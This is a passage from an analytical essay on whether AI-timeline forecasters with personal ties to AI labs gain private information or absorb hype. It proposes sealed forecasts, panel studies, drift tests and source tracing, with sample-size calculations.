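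If Norwegians know more about Danish companies, that knowledge should lead them to reject some as well as recommend others. The effect was also stronger for companies with their home country in their name, although an analyst learns nothing new about a company's prospects from its name. Both points suggest that the effect comes from bias rather than better information.

A single friendship could have all three effects. An analyst who knows a chief executive well might hear news early, repeat the executive's opinions to colleagues and hesitate to tell clients to sell. Studies of returns measure only the net result. After Reg FD, for example, analysts could still have had some insight into fellow alumni, with favouritism cancelling it out and leaving the school-tie premium near zero.

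### Where AI forecasts differ

An analyst who covers a dozen companies can check 48 quarterly earnings forecasts a year, but transformative AI has never arrived, so people who forecast it have no past cases to check. Even with years of recommendations to study, Cohen and colleagues could estimate the school-tie premium only roughly.

Near the end of a quarter, a chief executive also knows most of the quarter's sales, and so has a good idea of the earnings that analysts are trying to predict. But nobody at a frontier lab knows when AGI will arrive. The finance studies are therefore better evidence that a lab employee's friends could predict the next model than that they could predict when AI will transform the economy.

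Share prices roughly reflect what the public already knows, so researchers can use them to identify people who know more. No comparable price exists for the arrival of AGI, so a researcher would have to judge what a well-informed outsider should have predicted. Reg FD also restricted private tips across the American stock market on a single known date, while Britain's rules stayed the same. A test of AI forecasters would need a similarly clear change in who had access to private information.

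Fund managers also find out sooner than AI forecasters when they are wrong. A manager who acts on a neighbour's bad tip may lose money within months and learn to trust that neighbour less. A forecaster who adopts a friend's forecast of AGI in 2035 may not learn until then whether it was right, and can pass it on to many other people in the meantime.

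## Tests that would separate information from hype

If lab ties give forecasters real information, they should also improve forecasts that come due within months, so researchers could test whether the ties help without waiting until 2035. They could also track how forecasters' predicted dates change over time, trace where their claims came from, and check how they respond to good and bad news.

### Sealed forecasts of unreleased results

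Labs usually know a model's test scores before they publish them. Each month, an organiser could ask a few dozen forecasters about unreleased results, such as whether Anthropic's next model will exceed a given score. Everyone would answer the same questions on the same day, and the organiser would record each forecaster's lab ties and keep the answers sealed until the results came out.

If ties to labs give forecasters private information, it should help them mainly on questions about the next few months. If ties expose them to hype, they should overestimate the chance of fast progress over both short and long periods. If people who already expect early dates are more likely to form ties, forecasters with ties should do about as well as outsiders who predict equally early dates. If forecasters with ties follow AI more closely, they should do about as well as outsiders who follow it just as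 closely.

Another test is to look at forecasters with ties to a single lab. Someone with a friend at OpenAI may hear about OpenAI's next model but probably not about Google's. Skill and careful reading should help in forecasting both companies' results, so an advantage on OpenAI's alone would suggest private information.

The rules should keep forecasters from gaming their scores. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) recalls leading his mathematics department's World Cup forecasting tournament with a few games left and protecting his lead by giving much more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. Collecting every forecast in advance prevents this. Forecasters should also have to answer every question, since *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that people can otherwise improve their Brier scores by choosing easy ones.

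Even a fair comparison of Brier scores could miss hype. Suppose labs reach 40 of 100 milestones. An outsider who knows only the overall rate answers 40% every time and scores 0.24. A lab employee's friend answers 90% for the 40 milestones that labs reach and 40% for the 60 they miss, and scores 0.10. The friend is far more accurate, but the friend's probabilities add up to 60 expected successes instead of 40, so the friend has picked up both information and hype.

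*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that separates these effects. Its example is a researcher who tosses two coins and asks for the chance of two heads.

- **Information:** A forecaster who learns how the first coin landed answers 50% or 0%, and these answers track the outcome.
- **Noise:** A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated coin for the first one also answers 50% or 0%, but the changes have nothing to do with the outcome.
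- **Bias:** A forecaster who wrongly thinks that each coin lands heads 60% of the time answers 36%, when the right answer is 25%.

Dinner with lab staff could add any of the three. The model can estimate how much each contributes to an accuracy gap between two groups, but only from forecasts of many events. Their shares may also change with the time range of the forecasts. According to Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of the study, working in teams gave forecasters more information on short-range questions and reduced their bias on long-range ones.

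The sealed test is most likely to mislead because the best-informed people may not take part. OpenAI forbids employees to use confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets, according to the report quoted by Slashdot. Offering a flat fee instead of prizes would reduce the temptation, but people with confidential information might still decline, and the test would then understate the value of ties to labs.

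The same test would be hard to run on prediction markets. Roberts (2026), in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*, describes an unprecedented amount of betting on inside information, but traders use pseudonyms, as *ForesightFlow* (2026) notes, so researchers can rarely connect a bet to a friendship or a job. Measuring how much information leaked into a price is also hard. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) tried this on eighteen markets about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and only one had all the data the method required.

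### How many questions the sealed test needs

Suppose forecasters with ties have an average Brier score 0.02 better than forecasters without them. To detect this, researchers would subtract the score of the group with ties from the score of the group without them on each question and check whether the average difference is reliably above zero. Pairing the scores removes the effect of some questions being harder than others.

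The number of independent questions required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where δ is the true difference and σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the groups were equally accurate, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With σ = 0.15 and δ = 0.02, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0225 / 0.0004, or about 440 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of calculation to people who compare language models, so that they can tell beforehand whether a test is worth running.

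A standard deviation of 0.15 is plausible for groups that disagree moderately. If one group says 60% and the other 45%, the first scores better by about 0.14 when the event happens and worse by about 0.16 when it doesn't. If both outcomes are equally likely, the standard deviation of that difference is 0.15. The figure varies a lot in practice. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) compared AI forecasts before and after the models deliberated, and found standard deviations between 0.117 and 0.308 across its four set-ups. It used a different accuracy score, but a range that wide changes the required number of questions sevenfold.

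| True Brier difference | Standard deviation of paired differences | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.15 | 110 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 440 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 1,770 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 1,770 |

The AI Digest survey for 2025 had eleven questions, of which ten produced an answer. At that rate, 440 questions would take 44 years.

AI could write questions much faster. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 questions and resolved nearly all of them itself. Expert forecasters reviewed a sample and fully accepted about 75% of it. If the acceptance rate were the same for questions about AI labs, an organiser would have to generate about 590 to keep 440.

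It is harder to find independent questions than to find many questions. *ForecastBench* (2024), a forecasting test for AI models, treats its questions as independent and warns that this could make its results look more certain than they are. The problem would be worse for questions about a few labs, because one strong model can raise scores on dozens of benchmarks at once. Suppose questions come in groups of ten, each about a single release, and the paired differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The organiser would then need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many questions, or about 1,240.

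Showing that the advantage fades over longer ranges takes even more questions. If ties improve scores by 0.02 on questions about the next three months but not at all on questions about two years ahead, detecting that difference requires about 880 independent questions at each range. The long-range questions also take two years to resolve. However many questions it used, a test with six well-connected forecasters would provide little evidence about other well-connected forecasters.

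### Following people who join, leave or move

To separate selection from the effect of lab ties, researchers could recruit several hundred people who might take a lab job and ask them each month for their AI timeline forecasts. When someone joined a lab, left one or moved in with lab staff, they would compare that person with someone in the same field who had given similar forecasts over the previous year and whose ties hadn't changed. If joiners' forecasts moved from 2036 to 2032 while their matches' forecasts moved from 2036 to 2033, joining would explain about one year of the four-year shift.

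| Explanation | Before the tie | While it lasts | After it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | No unusual dates | Dates move soon after access begins, earlier or later | The advantage in accuracy fades within months |
| Hype | No unusual dates | Dates gradually become earlier | Dates may drift back as enthusiastic contacts fall away |
| Selection | Dates are already early | Dates move in step with the matches' | No particular change |
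| Closer attention | Dates change when the person starts studying AI | Little further change relative to the matches | No particular change |

Matching could fail if people join because they have just begun to change their minds about timelines. Someone who becomes convinced in March that AGI is near might apply in April and start in July, while their forecast is still shifting. The job would then appear to have caused a change that was already under way. Comparing people who got an offer with people who narrowly missed one would help, since both groups wanted the job.

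Sample size is also a problem here. If the difference between matched people's forecast revisions has a standard deviation of four years, detecting a one-year effect takes about 126 pairs. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel might include about 24 people who join a lab over three years, which would be enough to detect only an effect of about 2.3 years or more.

A lab could run a cleaner version by randomly assigning volunteer forecasters to three groups. One group would read confidential results without meeting the staff. Another would have lunch for a week with staff who had agreed not to discuss unreleased work. The third would do neither. If only the readers changed their forecasts, that would be good evidence that information matters. If the lunch group moved to earlier dates without learning any secrets, enthusiasm would be the likelier cause. However, the lab would have to trust outsiders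 with its secrets, and it could choose to show them only its most impressive results.

### Checking for predictable drift

Rational forecasters can't expect their own probabilities to rise or fall on average. Someone who is certain that next month's news will move their probability from 30% to 40% already has reason to say 40%.

This fixes the average change but not how often the changes are upward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to read the result. Their confidence has a 99% chance of rising by one point and a 1% chance of falling by 99 points, so they can confidently predict an increase even though the average change is zero.

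The same can happen with timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive in 2030 and a 20% chance that it will arrive in 2060, so the average date is 2036. If next year's evidence will settle which date is right, there is an 80% chance that the average moves six years earlier and a 20% chance that it moves 24 years later, so the expected change is zero (0.8 × 6 = 0.2 × 24). If the evidence came in small pieces, the forecaster might move the average earlier many times in a row without making a mistake.

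*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* cautions against telling people whose beliefs keep shifting in one direction to adopt the trend's apparent endpoint immediately. A commenter adds that the shift may come from treating connected reports as independent, in which case the person should reverse some of it.

Researchers could test for drift by collecting forecasters' monthly probabilities for many dated events and averaging the changes. If ties to labs provide private information, the probabilities of forecasters with ties should not drift on average, but they should move before everyone else's. If ties spread hype, these forecasters' probabilities of fast progress should rise as they spend time with lab staff and fall as deadlines approach. If selection explains why forecasters with ties differ from others, their probabilities should show no extra rise after a tie begins. If closer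 attention to AI explains the difference, their probabilities should change when they start studying AI but not drift steadily afterwards.

Published medians are unsuitable for this because the rule applies to probabilities and average dates but not to medians. In the example above, the median starts at 2030 and can only stay there or jump to 2060, so on average it moves six years later.

A bigger problem is that we can observe only one history of AI. Suppose that in 2018, progress as fast as we've seen had a 30% chance of happening. Rational forecasters would then all have moved to much earlier dates in three out of ten possible histories, and we may live in one of those. Surveying a thousand forecasters wouldn't help, because they all saw the same events, such as the release of ChatGPT. Kokotajlo's move from 2070 to 2027 could therefore reflect good reasoning about surprising news, or a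 failure in 2018 to take seriously what he could already have known.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a related test that doesn't require anyone to know the correct probability. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who starts at 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25, so their total movement should average 0.25 by the time the answer is known.

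Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than 3,000 forecasters predicting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. The test is very weak for a single event. If a forecaster starts at 50%, total movement must exceed 2.07 to reject rationality with 95% confidence, which would take 52 swings of 20 percentage points each. If the forecaster reports only an average date, no sequence of revisions can prove irrationality, because some set of possible outcomes would make it reasonable. Augenblick and Rabin also say that other tests are better at detecting drift in one direction.

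Carlsmith's experience suggests a way to check one person's forecasts before the outcome is known. He once published a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together, these implied that he would put the danger at only about 8% once such systems existed. He realised he expected to be far more worried than that, so his 5% was too low.

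An organiser could apply the same test to timeline forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the next model will complete eight-hour tasks reliably, and puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 40% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The forecaster's overall probability of AGI by 2030 should now be 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%. If the forecaster publishes 20%, we know the forecasts are inconsistent before we see how the next model performs.

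Forecasters who expect their views to change don't always have reason to change them now. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* argues that when people sort themselves into like-minded groups, their beliefs often change in predictable ways. Someone about to move to Berkeley might expect their AI timeline to be shorter in a year. They should shorten it partway now if they expect to learn something there, but not if they expect only to absorb their housemates' mood. Similarly, someone who is afraid of flying needn't raise their estimate of the odds of a crash today just because they know they will believe a higher one on the plane.

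### Tracing claims to their origins

Another test is to trace each claim behind a set of forecasts back to the original observation or measurement. Suppose twelve forecasters believe that AI makes lab engineers four times as fast. If nine cite Anthropic's staff survey, two cite an essay that relied on that survey, and one measured the effect at a different company, the claim has only two original sources.

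Tracing the claims behind forecasters' early dates to their sources could help separate these explanations. If the forecasters have private information, the claims should come from several people who saw different things inside labs. If they are repeating hype, the claims should come from a few confident remarks with no measurements to support them. If they are just paying closer attention, the claims should come from public documents. If selection explains the early dates, the claims should predate the forecasters' ties to labs.

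Tracing an idea to its source relies on people remembering where they got it and being free to say so. It can overcount independent sources, because two engineers who don't know each other may both have been swayed by the same presentation from their chief executive. Tracing also can't establish who is right, because a single careful measurement can be better evidence than ten separate guesses.

A supplementary experiment could adapt a proposal from a commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, who suggested asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's, and then asking again. Researchers could show everyone two opinions and tell half the participants that one speaker got the idea from the other. If that half count sources properly, they should change their estimates less than the rest. The experiment would be cheap, but participants who have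 just read about a shared source may be more careful than they would be in casual conversation.

### Comparing responses to good and bad news

If ties spread hype, forecasters who have them should move their dates more after an impressive result than after an equally informative disappointment. If ties give forecasters private information or make them more attentive, they should respond in proportion to the strength of the evidence, whichever way it points. If only selection is at work, forecasters with ties should start from earlier dates but respond to news as other people do.

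A forecaster should move further in response to the outcome they thought less likely. If they think there is an 80% chance that the next model will impress them, and impressive news would bring their average date one month closer, disappointing news should push it back four months. If they moved by one month in either case, their date would drift earlier by 0.6 months per release on average (0.8 − 0.2), even though the equal responses looked fair.

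Researchers would therefore have to ask forecasters beforehand how likely each result seemed, then compare the average change in their forecasts with zero. They would also have to account for the labs' habit of announcing successes and staying quiet about failures. One solution is to show forecasters invented but realistic reports, randomly assigning each person to read good or bad news. However, people may react less strongly to a report they know is invented.

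Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found in a national survey about wages that people changed their expectations more after receiving better offers than they had expected than after worse ones. For AI timelines, a similar imbalance in favour of earlier dates wouldn't have to come from optimism, since someone afraid of AI might also find alarming progress easier to believe than a delay.

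### What forecasters and labs could publish

Most of these tests would be easier if forecasters stated their own estimate separately from the one they reach after deferring to others. A forecaster might write, "My own model gives 2032, but after giving weight to people who disagree, I'd say 2036." Anyone combining forecasts could then use the 2032 figure to avoid counting the same opinions repeatedly.

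Forming an independent judgment takes time, and a commenter on the same essay on deference warns that the two views "bleed into each other over time". Forecasters may also not want to publish a personal figure that looks extreme beside the consensus.

Disclosing ties would help most if forecasters gave the kind of tie and the date it began, because a before-and-after comparison needs both. It would also reduce the privacy of partners, friends and housemates who never chose to publish a forecast. Forecasters could instead give the details in confidence to a survey organiser, who would publish only group results. That would be enough for research, but someone reading a single forecast still wouldn't know about its writer's ties.

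Labs could publish a few measures of internal progress on fixed dates, whether the results were good or bad. These measures might include the length of tasks that unreleased models can handle, the share of research time that AI saves, and the number of projects that AI completes without help. The definitions would have to stay the same, or a lab could switch to whichever measure looked best that quarter.

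Publishing the figures would show competitors how far ahead a lab is and could push them to go faster. A three-month delay would reduce both effects, but friends of lab staff would keep most of their head start. An outside evaluator such as METR could instead check the figures and publish only a summary, though readers would then have to trust the evaluator.

If one lab adopted such a schedule and another didn't, researchers would have a natural experiment similar to the one created by Regulation FD, the American ban on private tips to analysts. Only people with friends at the first lab should lose their advantage on the published measures. If they still gave earlier dates after everyone had the same figures, private information about those measures could no longer be the reason.
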